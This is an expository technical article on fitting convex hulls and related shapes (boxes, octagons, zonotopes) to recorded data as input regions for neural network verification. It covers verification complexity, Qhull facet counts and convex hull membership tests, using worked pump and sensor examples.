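# Convex hulls of data as input regions in neural network verification

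## Safety verification and the choice of input region

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained neural network meets a requirement for every input in a set, called the input region. A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier. In most published work the input region is a box, which sets a lower and upper limit for each input variable but does not restrict how the variables vary together. A box therefore contains combinations of values that never occur in practice, and a proof can fail on one of them even though the network would behave correctly in use. An alternative is to fit the region to recorded data by taking the data's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every data point.

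Good results on a finite list of test inputs do not establish how a network behaves on other inputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) recounts the best-known demonstration, in which Szegedy and co-workers showed that pixel changes too small for a person to notice can change the label an accurate network assigns to an image.

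### What a verifier has to prove

A neural network computes a function f that turns one list of numbers, x, into another, f(x), through a series of layers. Each unit, or neuron, in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, u), which leaves a positive sum u unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU is active when its output is positive and inactive when it is zero. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) explains that these states matter for proofs because the whole network is a linear function of its input, plus a constant, as long as no ReLU changes state. A ReLU network therefore consists of flat pieces joined at creases.

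A verifier takes a network f, an input region X and a property P, and determines whether f(x) satisfies P for every x in X. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid another. It takes five measurements, including the distance between the two aircraft and their angles and speeds, and selects one of five advisories. One benchmark property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Here X is defined by an interval for each of the five measurements, and P is the condition that the selected advisory is not "clear of conflict".

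A verifier can report that the property holds, that it is violated (usually with a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates P), or that the outcome is unknown. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. A verifier is complete if it also reports only genuine violations and never returns "unknown". Many fast verifiers give up completeness by using bound propagation, which carries ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer and produces ranges wider than the true ones. The property is proved if the whole output range satisfies P, but it may still hold if the range does not.

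The field's annual competition penalises unsound answers heavily. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an incorrect result lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earned nothing. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. This in effect enlarged the input region, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. The organisers now require submitted inputs to satisfy the original constraints exactly. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but the network runs in finite precision, so their results can still differ very close to the boundary of a property.

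### Why verification is hard

The verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time, and one that did would do the same for many other hard problems. Katz and co-workers presented the result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange found and repaired flaws in the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

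In the repaired proof, the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Once the active ReLUs are fixed, every step of the network is linear, and the search for a counterexample becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But k ReLUs allow up to 2ᵏ patterns of active and inactive units, which for k = 50 is more than 10¹⁵. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Other simplifications help much less. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard for networks with a single layer and for regions that constrain each input separately, and Bournez, Cohen and Wurm prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) that it is NP-complete on convex regions for networks at most four neurons wide.

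Verification time also depends on the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an exact algorithm whose running time grows as n^((ℓ − 1)d), where n is the width of the network, ℓ the number of layers and d the number of inputs. For three layers of width 50 and five inputs, this is 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷. This is a worst-case bound, and practical tools are often much faster.

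Sälzer and Lange's proof that the problem is in NP allows any list of linear inequalities on the inputs, so replacing a box with a more elaborate flat-sided region leaves the problem in the same complexity class. The proof does not show how the replacement affects running times.

### Boxes, polytopes and convex hulls

To define the shapes, suppose a small network monitors a pump and takes two inputs, the pump's speed x₁ and its flow x₂, each on a scale from 0 to 4. An operator has recorded five pairs of values: (0, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (4, 4) and (2, 2).

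The box around these data is the square 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 4, which has area 16. It contains the point (4, 0), which represents full speed with no flow, although nothing like it appears in the records.

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The convex hull of the five records is the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (2, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 2). Its area is 4, a quarter of the box's. The fifth record, (2, 2), lies in the interior. The hull and the box are both polytopes, bounded regions with flat sides.

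There are two standard ways to write a polytope down:

- The vertex description (V-representation) lists the corners. Every point of the polytope is then an average of the corners with convex weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to one. The record (2, 2), for example, is half of (0, 0) plus half of (4, 4), so its convex weights are ½ on each of those corners and zero on the other two.
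- The facet description (H-representation) lists linear inequalities, one for each flat side. For the pump data these are x₁ ≤ 2x₂, x₂ ≤ 2x₁, 3x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 4 and 3x₂ − 2x₁ ≤ 4. The point (4, 0) breaks the first of them, since 4 is greater than 0, and so lies outside the hull.

In two dimensions, describing a region by its corners is as short as describing it by inequalities. In higher dimensions the lengths can differ greatly, and a box with ten inputs needs only 20 inequalities but has 1,024 corners. The convex hull of a dataset is already described by points, but its inequalities have to be computed. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) uses the usual name for this conversion from corners to inequalities, the convex hull problem. The computation it requires rises steeply with the number of dimensions.

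The choice between the two regions can change the answer to a verification query. Suppose the pump network has a single ReLU that computes a warning signal, f(x) = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the property is that the signal never exceeds 2. The property is false over the box, because (4, 0) gives a signal of 4, but it is true over the hull, where the signal never exceeds 1. This bound holds because x₁ − x₂ is linear, so it reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner, and its values at the hull's four corners are 0, 1, 0 and −1.

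Two other uses of convex hulls in this field have similar names. Müller and colleagues and *ReLU Hull Approximation* (2024) take convex hulls of activation functions. The graph of a ReLU is a bent line, and its convex hull over an interval around zero is a triangle, which is easier for a verifier to handle. Preimage methods, such as *PREMAP* (2024) and its successor by Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, start from a set of outputs and approximate the set of all inputs that lead to it. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method that encloses those inputs in a convex hull. A hull of recorded data, by contrast, is fixed before the verifier analyzes the network.

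### Where input regions come from

Most verification research has used small neighbourhoods of single inputs. For an image, the analyst asks whether the network's label stays the same whenever each pixel changes by at most ε, so the neighbourhood is a small box with equal sides. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls this approach "data as specification" and objects that it certifies only the surroundings of the chosen reference inputs. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) argues that such neighbourhoods are too restrictive to cover a broader set of unseen test data. Fijalkow had similarly called the specification the main weakness of robustness verification in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). The method also transfers poorly between fields. Every point near an image is another image, but a sentence must first be encoded as a list of numbers, and Flinkow,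 Casadio and colleagues point out in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) that the neighbourhood of this encoding may contain no other valid sentence.

Controllers are a better starting point for choosing an input region, because their inputs are physical quantities with known limits. The intervals in ACAS Xu, for example, come from the physical meaning of distance, speed and angle. But physical requirements don't always form a box. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) studies a spacecraft approaching a docking target, where octagons bound the permitted positions and velocities. It notes that the tightest box around a slanted region can be arbitrarily larger than the region.

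The remaining source for the input region is recorded data, which verification already relies on more than is apparent from its formal statements. Flinkow and colleagues mention in a footnote that when a specification leaves some input unconstrained, practitioners infer default bounds from the data. This amounts to taking the smallest and largest recorded value of each input, which discards all information about how the inputs vary together. A convex hull of the same records keeps some of that information.

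### The specification problem

Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) describe a difficulty in choosing the input region. The inputs that a network will meet in operation, usually called the data manifold, usually form a small part of all the inputs it could accept. A specification should quantify only over inputs on the manifold, because there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs that never occur. In most applications, however, nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the manifold. The usual substitute is a union of small regions around every training input, but training sets contain thousands to hundreds of millions of items, so it is infeasible to write them directly into a specification.

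The argument depends on the network staying in normal operation. A broken sensor or an attacker can produce inputs that would not appear in genuine operating data, and engineers will sometimes want a guarantee that covers them. Cordeiro and colleagues recognise a class of properties, which they call hyper-properties, that require guarantees for every possible input.

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) used a verifier to check whether a classifier of handwritten digits is always confident when it labels an image as a 0 or a 9. With no restriction on the input, the verifier returned images of meaningless noise, which were valid counterexamples but revealed little about how the classifier treats digits. The researchers then trained a second model to estimate which images are typical and restricted the search to those. The new counterexamples came from within the data distribution,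 but the input region now depended on how well the second model had learned.

A convex hull requires no second model and contains every recorded input by construction, but it is still only another approximation of the unknown set. Real data can curve or fall into separate clusters, and a convex set that contains the data must also include the space between the points. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* shows that in ACAS Xu, the inputs that lead to the advisory "weak left" form an irregular shape. The convex hull of these inputs also contains inputs that lead to other advisories.

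### Tightness, coverage and cost

The convex hull of a data set lies inside the box around the same data, so a proof over the box also holds over the hull. Computing the hull is therefore worthwhile only when the box proof fails or takes too long.

Verification over an enclosing box can fail even when the box contains no real counterexample. In the docking problem of Yarbrough and colleagues, the aim is to show that a function stays below zero throughout the permitted region. The verifier finds a linear upper bound on the function and then maximizes that bound. In one direction, the maximum over the enclosing box was +23.1, at a corner outside the permitted region, so the attempt was inconclusive. Over the permitted region itself, the maximum of the same linear function was −0.82, which completed the proof. This region came from design requirements, but the same reasoning applies to a polytope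 fitted to data.

A region is tight if it contains few inputs beyond those that can occur. A tighter region gives the verifier fewer impossible inputs to rule out, but it tends to have lower coverage, which is the probability that a new input will fall inside the region. This is because shrinking a region around past records makes the next record more likely to land outside. Regions also differ in the time and memory needed to compute them, to write them in a form that the verifier accepts, and to complete the proof over them.

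Coverage matters because a proof gives no guarantee about any input outside its region, however close the input is to the boundary. In the pump example, the property could be proved only because the hull excludes full speed with no flow, but a blocked pipe would produce exactly that reading.

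## Geometry: how much tighter a convex hull is than a box

The share of a box that a convex hull excludes depends on how closely the inputs vary together. Sensors that measure the same quantity are a simple example, because their readings should be nearly equal.

### Two sensors

Suppose two temperature sensors sit side by side. Each reads from 0 to 10, and the two readings never differ by more than 1. An operator has six records: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (9, 10), (10, 9) and (10, 10).

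The box around these records is a square of area 100. The hull is a hexagon with the six records as its corners, forming a narrow band along the square's diagonal. It leaves out two right-angled triangles, each with shorter sides of length 9 and an area of 40.5, so the hull's area is 100 − 81 = 19. Here the hull happens to equal the set of all readings the sensors can produce. Real records seldom reach every extreme, so the hull is usually smaller than that set.

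A network with two ReLUs can compute how much the two sensor readings differ, f(x) = |x₁ − x₂| = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The property to prove is that f never exceeds 2. This is true over the hull, where f is at most 1, but false over the box, which contains the point (10, 0), where f is 10.

The hull also makes the proof easier to find. The crudest form of bound propagation gives each neuron a separate range and ignores any link between neurons. On the box, x₁ − x₂ runs from −10 to 10, so each ReLU can reach 10 and the method bounds f by 20, twice the true maximum. On the hull, x₁ − x₂ runs from −1 to 1, so each ReLU can reach 1 and the bound is 2, which is still twice the true maximum but low enough to prove the property.

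The hull helps when the network's output depends on a combination of inputs that stays within narrow limits in the data, which in this example is the difference x₁ − x₂. It does not help with a property that depends on one sensor alone, because each reading still takes every value from 0 to 10 somewhere in the hull. Nor does it help with a property that depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂, which runs from 0 to 20 over both the hull and the box.

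### More sensors

The gap between box and hull widens quickly as the number of sensors grows. Suppose d sensors are each scaled to read from 0 to 1, and their largest and smallest readings never differ by more than r. The share of the box that satisfies this condition equals the probability that d independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1 all fall within r of each other.

To find that probability, let m be the smallest of the d numbers. Any of the d sensors can supply it, which contributes a factor of d. The other d − 1 numbers must then lie between m and m + r, which has probability r^(d−1) if m is at most 1 − r. If m is larger, the interval ends at 1 and the probability is (1 − m)^(d−1). Integrating over all values of m gives

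d·(1 − r)·r^(d−1) + r^d = d·r^(d−1) − (d − 1)·r^d.

For r = 0.1, the share is 0.19 with two sensors, as in the example above. It falls to 0.028 with three, 0.00046 with five and about 9.1 × 10⁻⁹ with ten. More than 99.999999% of the ten-sensor box therefore consists of readings that cannot occur.

Such volumes overstate the benefit to a verifier. A ten-dimensional cube with edges of 0.16 has about the same volume as the ten-sensor region, so even a moderate reduction in width produces an enormous reduction in volume over ten dimensions. The bounds on the network depend instead on the largest possible disagreement between two given sensors, which falls from 1 to 0.1 whether there are two sensors or ten.

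The hull of real records may also be much smaller than the region of possible readings. With ten sensors, that region has 2 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 2,046 corners, and the hull fills it only if the records include all of them. A hull that doesn't fill the region can miss new data, and coverage measures how much.

An analyst can also cover the band with many small boxes. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) describes the usual procedure, which is to divide the range of each input into parts to form a grid of boxes, then discard the boxes that do not intersect the set of interest. A finer grid fits better but takes more computation. For the two sensors, ten boxes suffice. Each covers an interval of length 1 for x₁ and an interval of length at most 3 for x₂, and f never exceeds 2 in any of them. For ten sensors, a grid with ten parts per sensor has 10¹⁰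 boxes, of which 9,208 are enough to cover all possible readings. Their combined volume is still about a hundred times that of the region they cover.

### Testing the corners is not a proof

A hull has finitely many corners, so the network can be run on each of them, but a property that holds at every corner need not hold throughout the hull. Checking the corners is enough to prove an upper bound on f(x) = |x₁ − x₂| because that function is convex. Its value at a weighted average of points never exceeds the same weighted average of its values at those points. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of corners, so the function is never larger inside the hull than at the corner where it is largest.

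Neural networks are not convex in general. Consider

g(x) = ReLU(1 − |x₁ + x₂ − 10|),

which a network with two layers of ReLUs computes exactly. At the six corners of the sensor hull, x₁ + x₂ is 0, 1, 1, 19, 19 and 20. The expression inside the outer ReLU is negative each time, so g is 0 at every corner. At (5, 5), halfway between (0, 0) and (10, 10), g is 1. A test of the corners would therefore support the false claim that g is 0 throughout the hull.

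Random tests would reveal that g can be positive, since it is positive on about a tenth of the hull. But multiplying |x₁ + x₂ − 10| by 1,000 shrinks that part to about 0.01% of the hull without lowering the peak. Testing the corners of a box is no more reliable than testing the corners of the hull, and a proof over either region has to account for how the network behaves between them.

### Shapes between the box and the hull

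The exact hull becomes hard to compute as the number of inputs grows, mainly because it can have very many sides. Several simpler shapes fit the data more tightly than a box, though less tightly than the hull.

The template polytope is the most general of these regions. The analyst chooses directions c₁, …, cₖ before looking at the data, then measures how far the data extend in each one. For direction cᵢ, this distance is measured by hᵢ, the largest value of the weighted sum cᵢ·x over all the records. The region is the set of points x that satisfy cᵢ·x ≤ hᵢ for every direction. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses template polytopes to group the states of a system that a neural network controls. Bacci and Parker's earlier work used plain intervals, which they describe as coarser.

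A template polytope always contains the hull. Any point x of the hull is an average of records xᵢ with convex weights λᵢ, so c·x is the same weighted average of the numbers c·xᵢ. None of those numbers exceeds h, so their average doesn't either, and x satisfies every inequality. A proof over the template polytope is therefore also a proof over the hull. Adding directions can only shrink the region, and it becomes the hull itself once the list includes the outward normal of each of the hull's sides.

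A box is the template polytope whose directions are the positive and negative input axes. Adding the difference between every pair of inputs as a direction gives constraints of the form xᵢ − xⱼ ≤ c. For the two sensors, these are x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 and x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1, and together with the limits of the box they describe the hull exactly. The same holds for d sensors that agree within r, provided the records include every corner of the region. For ten sensors, the region has 2,046 corners but can be described with 110 inequalities.

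Miné, in *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, allows constraints on sums as well as differences, in the form ±x ± y ≤ c. He calls the regions octagons because they have at most eight sides in two dimensions. He designed them for proving that programs are free of errors, as a compromise between intervals, which are fast but imprecise, and general polytopes, whose memory use in practice grows exponentially with the number of variables. Octagons need memory proportional to the square of the number of variables and time proportional to its cube.

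The upper and lower limits on sums may add little precision. *Analyzing the Analyzers* (2026) measured the precision of octagons in program analysis and found a mean of 77.2% with these limits and 76.6% without them. The limits are also redundant in the sensor example, because the readings rise and fall together. They would matter for inputs where one rises as the other falls, such as the flows through two valves that share a fixed total.

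Constraints on pairs of inputs cannot express a relation among three or more. Suppose three inputs are the shares of three fuels in a mixture, and the records are the pure fuels (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The shares add up to 1 at every point of the hull. An octagon also contains (0, 0, 0), where they add up to 0, and (½, ½, ½), where they add up to 1.5.

Another approach is to rotate the box. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study networks that classify sentences, and enclose the encodings of a sentence's variants in a region. They consider the convex hull the ideal shape but infeasible to compute in so many dimensions. Instead, they use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find perpendicular directions along which the data spread most. They then rotate the data to line these directions up with the axes and draw a box around the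 result.

For the two sensors, the directions are the sum and the difference of the readings. The sum runs from 0 to 20 and the difference from −1 to 1, which gives a rotated box of area 20, close to the hull's 19. But one of its corners is (0.5, −0.5), and the sensors cannot read below 0. A rotated box can extend beyond the original box, so a proof over the original box does not necessarily cover it. The intersection of the two boxes avoids this problem, and in this example it is exactly the hull.

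Another alternative is a zonotope, which Liu and colleagues define as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that varies freely between −1 and 1. The sensor hull is a zonotope with centre (5, 5) and vectors (4.5, 4.5), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The long vector represents the temperature both sensors measure, and the short ones represent each sensor's separate error. A hull for ten sensors would need only eleven vectors.

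The fit is exact because this hull is symmetric about its centre, as every zonotope must be. A triangle fits poorly, since any zonotope that contains it has at least twice its area. Star sets, which Liu and colleagues also describe, need not be symmetric because their coefficients can range over any polytope. A convex hull is a star set whose coefficients are convex weights.

The sensor data make the simpler shapes look better than they do on the pump records from the previous section. Those records, (0, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (4, 4) and (2, 2), show the differences between the shapes more clearly. The last column of the table gives the maximum of 3x₁ − 2x₂, which one side of the hull bounds directly.

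| Region | Area, two sensors | Area, pump | Maximum of 3x₁ − 2x₂, pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 100 | 16 | 12 |
| Rotated box | 20 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Box with pairwise differences | 19 | 7 | 6 |
| Zonotope | 19 | 5 | 5 |
| Convex hull | 19 | 4 | 4 |

The pump zonotope has centre (2, 2) and vectors (1, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The warning signal from the previous section, max(0, x₁ − x₂), has the same maximum of 1 over all four alternatives to the box. An engineer who knows that a property depends on the difference between two inputs can therefore add a bound on that difference to the box and ignore the rest of the hull.

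More often, nobody knows in advance which directions matter. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) says it is challenging to choose a template beforehand that fits a set's shape, and instead derives the directions from the network's weights. *Automatic Dynamic Parallelotope Bundles for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2021) mentions earlier methods that take the directions from the principal components of sampled trajectories, much as Casadio and colleagues do with sentences.

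Using more directions also takes longer. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) enclosed the states that a controlled system can reach in three ways: in a box, in a polytope with 8 sides and in a polytope with 35 sides. More sides made the regions tighter, but computing time grew in proportion to the number of sides. These three works enclose the states that a system reaches rather than recorded inputs, but choosing directions is the same problem for both.

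The enclosing shape can also be curved. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) uses the hull of its sample points as the trust region for a learned model, and mentions an ellipsoid fitted to the spread of the data as an alternative. The smallest ellipse around the six sensor records has an area of about 28, and the readings in it differ by up to 1.41. It is looser than the other alternatives to the box.

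### Data that do not fill their hull

All these shapes are convex, so none can be tighter than the hull. The hull can still be mostly empty. If the records lie in a ring between circles of radius 0.9 and 1, their hull is the full disc, and the hole in the middle makes up 81% of its area.

For example, three of the six sensor records lie near (0, 0) and three near (10, 10), with none in between. If they come from a machine that is always either idle or at full load, the real operating region may be two small triangles with a combined area of 1, and the other 18 units of the hull's area are empty. The counterexample to the claim that g = 0, at (5, 5), lies in this empty area. The claim is true on both triangles because x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 on one and at least 19 on the other.

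Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, measured what can go wrong in such gaps. They trained small neural networks to approximate a known function on eight two-dimensional data sets, then searched for the input with the lowest predicted value. One search was limited to the convex hull, and another to a possibly curved outline around most of the data, learned by a one-class support vector machine.

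On banana-shaped data, the search over the hull ended at a point away from the data, where the network predicted −5.2 and the true value was about 3.3. With the learned outline, the error was 0.11. On data in two separate circles, the error was 3.65 with the hull and 0.01 with the learned outline. A verifier also searches its region for the worst input, so it will find such points and report them as counterexamples.

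The hull did badly even on one data set that roughly filled a square, with an error of 2.14 against 0.07. Schweidtmann and colleagues attribute this to noise, because a hull has to include every outlier. In the sensor example, one faulty record of (10, 0) would increase the hull's area from 19 to 59.5 and raise the maximum of |x₁ − x₂| from 1 to 10. The property f ≤ 2 would then be false over the hull as well. The same record would not change the box, so cleaning the data matters more for a hull than for a box.

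Holes and clusters are hard to see in data with many dimensions. Schweidtmann and colleagues look for them with persistent homology, which links records within a certain distance of each other and identifies the gaps that persist as that distance grows. The method found all the holes and separated clusters in their test data, but it could not distinguish the banana from a convex shape. In 20-dimensional operating data from a sulphur recovery plant in Italy, it found several lasting holes and a separate cluster, so the problem also occurs in real data.

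The usual remedy is to divide the data into clusters and take one hull for each. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, do this to keep an optimiser out of regions with little data. They either solve a separate problem for each cluster, possibly in parallel, or combine the clusters in one problem. The combined version gives each cluster a binary variable, requires exactly one of them to be 1, and makes the convex weights in each cluster add up to its variable. The chosen point must then lie in one of the hulls.

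A property holds over a union of hulls exactly when it holds over each hull, so the simplest method is to run one query per hull. Once the data are grouped into clusters, a box around each cluster may be enough. The sensor records fit in two boxes, 0 to 1 and 9 to 10 on each axis, with a combined area of 2. Within each box, the two readings in a record differ by at most 1, so two box queries prove f ≤ 2 without any hull.

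Casadio and colleagues also draw one box per cluster, but they do so to keep out sentences of other classes. A region around sentences of one class may contain sentences of another, and a correct network would then violate the property that the whole region gets one label. Since clustering does not always separate the classes, they also shrink the boxes until no known sentence of the wrong class remains, even if this excludes some sentences of the right class.

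Splitting the data also removes the guarantee between the pieces. A machine going from idle to full load passes through the middle of the band, even if nobody recorded it there, and a proof over two triangles does not cover that part of the band. Nobody can tell from the records alone whether a gap is impossible or merely unobserved, so someone who knows the machine has to decide. Liu and colleagues note that enough polytopes can approximate any closed and bounded region as accurately as required. But if every record becomes its own cluster, the union of hulls contains only the records, and verifying the network over it is the same as testing the network on each record.

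## Complexity results: what it costs to compute a convex hull

In high dimensions, it is infeasible to compute a convex hull's facet description, which is its list of inequalities, but the data points already supply its vertex description. Researchers often describe the hull itself as infeasible to compute. In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, for example, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) gave up on a hull of 1,904 sentences, each encoded as 384 numbers, because the time to compute the hull of N points in d dimensions grows as N^(d/2).

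### The number of facets

A polygon with N corners has N sides, or facets, and a three-dimensional polytope with N corners has at most 2N − 4 facets. In four or more dimensions, the number of facets can grow much faster than the number of corners.

The upper bound theorem, which McMullen proved, gives the exact maximum. As Fukuda (2022) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions in Polyhedral Computation*, no polytope with N corners in d dimensions has more facets than the cyclic polytope, the hull of N points on the curve (t, t², …, t^d). Its number of facets is

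C(N − ⌈d/2⌉, ⌊d/2⌋) + C(N − ⌊d/2⌋ − 1, ⌈d/2⌉ − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌊d/2⌋ and ⌈d/2⌉ are d/2 rounded down and up. For 100 points in ten dimensions this is C(95, 5) + C(94, 4) = 60,990,020. The points themselves take up 1,000 numbers, but the inequalities take up about 670 million. For a fixed d the maximum grows as N^⌊d/2⌋, so doubling the number of points in ten dimensions multiplies it by about 32.

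Real data seldom come near this maximum. Fukuda reports that for random points on a sphere, the average number of facets grows only in proportion to N once N is large. But the number of facets per point rises steeply with the dimension, from 2 in three dimensions to about 32 in five and 872,190 in ten. Small data sets have fewer facets per point. Barber reports in the *Qhull manual* that 70 points on a sphere in ten dimensions give about 375,000 facets, about 4% of the maximum for 70 points.

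A faster algorithm would not help in such cases, because it would still have to write out every inequality. *Approximate Convex Hulls* (2017) also identifies the number of inequalities, rather than the algorithm, as the obstacle in moderate dimensions.

Some hulls have few facets, as in the example of the ten sensors, but finding their inequalities can still be slow. According to Fukuda, some algorithms run in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and the output, provided that no d + 1 of the points lie on a common hyperplane (a flat surface of dimension d − 1). No known algorithm does this for all data.

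### Quickhull and its practical range

The usual method for computing facets is Quickhull, which Barber, Dobkin and Huhdanpaa extended from two dimensions to any number in *The Quickhull Algorithm for Convex Hulls* (1996). In d dimensions, it starts with the hull of d + 1 of the points and assigns each point outside that hull to a facet visible from it. It then takes the furthest point assigned to one of the facets, deletes every facet visible from that point, and connects the point to the rim of the hole with new facets. It discards points that now lie inside the hull and repeats until no point is left outside.

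Quickhull takes the furthest point first, which eliminates interior points early. With 10,000 random points in a three-dimensional cube, it processed 153 points on average and discarded the rest. The finished hulls had about 125 corners and 245 facets.

Barber's program Qhull implements the algorithm. The table lists the timings from his manual, measured on a 1.7 GHz processor, alongside the maximum number of facets for 100 points.

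| Dimensions | Maximum facets, 100 points | Points in Barber's test | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 3,000,000 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 4,850 | 120,000 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 152,000 | 6,000 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 3,460,375 | 300 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 60,990,020 | 70 | 4.8 |

Barber recommends Qhull for two to eight dimensions. A controller with five inputs, such as ACAS Xu, is well within this range, since a hull of 30,000 points in five dimensions took 5.1 seconds. He warns against trying 1,000 points in 16 dimensions, which he says would give on the order of 10²⁴ facets. That figure is N⁸ for N = 1,000 points, and it omits the division by 8! that appears in Qhull's performance notes. The maximum is about 2 × 10¹⁹ facets, which is still far too many to store.

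Rounding errors matter when the inequalities define a region for a proof. Qhull returns each facet as a pair of parallel planes, with all the data below the outer one and the facet's corners above the inner one. An analyst who wants the region to contain every record should therefore use the outer planes.

### What the data points give directly

Many questions about a hull need no facets. One is how far the hull extends in a given direction c. The answer is the same number that sets the limit for that direction in a template polytope,

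h(c) = max over i of c·xᵢ,

where x₁, …, x_N are the records. This takes N·d multiplications, or 731,136 for the 1,904 sentences, which a computer does in a few milliseconds. For the five pump records (0, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (4, 4) and (2, 2), the direction (3, −2) gives the values 0, 4, −1, 4 and 2. The hull therefore extends to 4, as its inequality 3x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 4 states. A verifier can use the same calculation to find the exact range of a neuron's weighted sum in the first layer.

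Another question is whether a given point q lies in the hull. It does if q is an average of the records, so the task is to find weights λ₁, …, λ_N that satisfy

λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N = q,

λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N = 1,

λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The first line stands for d equations, one per input, so this is a linear program with N unknown weights and d + 1 equations. For the sentences, it has 1,904 weights and 385 equations. But under the upper bound theorem, a hull of 1,904 points in 384 dimensions can have more than 10²⁵⁹ facets.

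If no such weights exist, there is a direction c in which q lies further out than every record, so that c·q > h(c). For the pump, the point (3, 3) is in the hull because it is a quarter of (0, 0) plus three quarters of (4, 4). The point (4, 0) is outside the hull because its value in the direction (1, −2) is 4, while no record has a value above 0. Either answer is therefore easy to check, given the weights or the direction.

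The weights must be non-negative. Without this condition, (4, 0) would pass as a member of the pump hull, with weights of −1/3 on (0, 0), 8/3 on (2, 1) and −4/3 on (1, 2). Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) used this kind of test on 109 data sets with up to 3,758 inputs in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, but the program as printed in their paper omits the condition.

Fukuda notes that many people test membership in the hull by first computing all its inequalities, and he advises against this because their number is often exponential in the dimension. This habit may explain part of the hull's reputation for being hard to compute, since it turns an easy problem into a very hard one.

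### How long a membership test takes

General-purpose solvers solve linear programs of moderate size quickly. In *First-order methods for the convex hull membership problem*, Filippozzi, Gonçalves and Santos (2021) timed Matlab's solver on related problems with up to 200 equations and 2,000 unknowns. On a laptop, the largest took 0.22 seconds when a solution existed and 0.04 seconds when none did.

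Larger data sets need methods that read the data repeatedly without solving the full program. One is the Triangle Algorithm, which Kalantari introduced in 2014. It keeps a current point p inside the hull and searches for a record at least as close to q as to p. If it finds one, it moves p to the point nearest q on the segment between p and that record. If no such record exists, the plane halfway between p and q separates q from the hull. Each step takes about N·d multiplications.

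The number of steps depends on where q lies. Filippozzi and colleagues tested several methods on sets of 500 to 100,000 random points with 100 inputs each. When q was well outside the hull, every method finished within four steps. When q was on the boundary, the Triangle Algorithm reached its step limit without an answer because it kept alternating between the same two corners. A version of the Frank-Wolfe method that can also move away from a corner needed 12 steps on average.

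In *Spherical Convex Hull Membership*, Kalantari (2026) adds a correction that combines the corners already visited, which removes this back-and-forth movement. He tested five methods on 14 public data sets by checking whether the hulls of two labelled groups meet, which reduces to a single membership test. The two methods that use the correction took about 0.1 seconds on 49,749 records with 300 inputs, and between 2 and 3 seconds on 32,561 records with 123 inputs. The other three methods finished neither case within the five-second limit. Both data sets contain identical records with opposite labels, so the hulls must meet, and these cases may be easier than others of the same size.

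These faster methods stop when p is within a small tolerance of q. Kalantari points out that this proves q is close to the hull but not that it is inside. A separating plane does prove that q is outside. If a guarantee depends on the answer, the analyst should verify a slightly enlarged hull or check the weights exactly.

### Removing interior points

Each record adds a weight to the linear program, so removing records saves time. The safest records to remove are those that are averages of others, such as (2, 2) in the pump data, because removing them leaves the hull unchanged.

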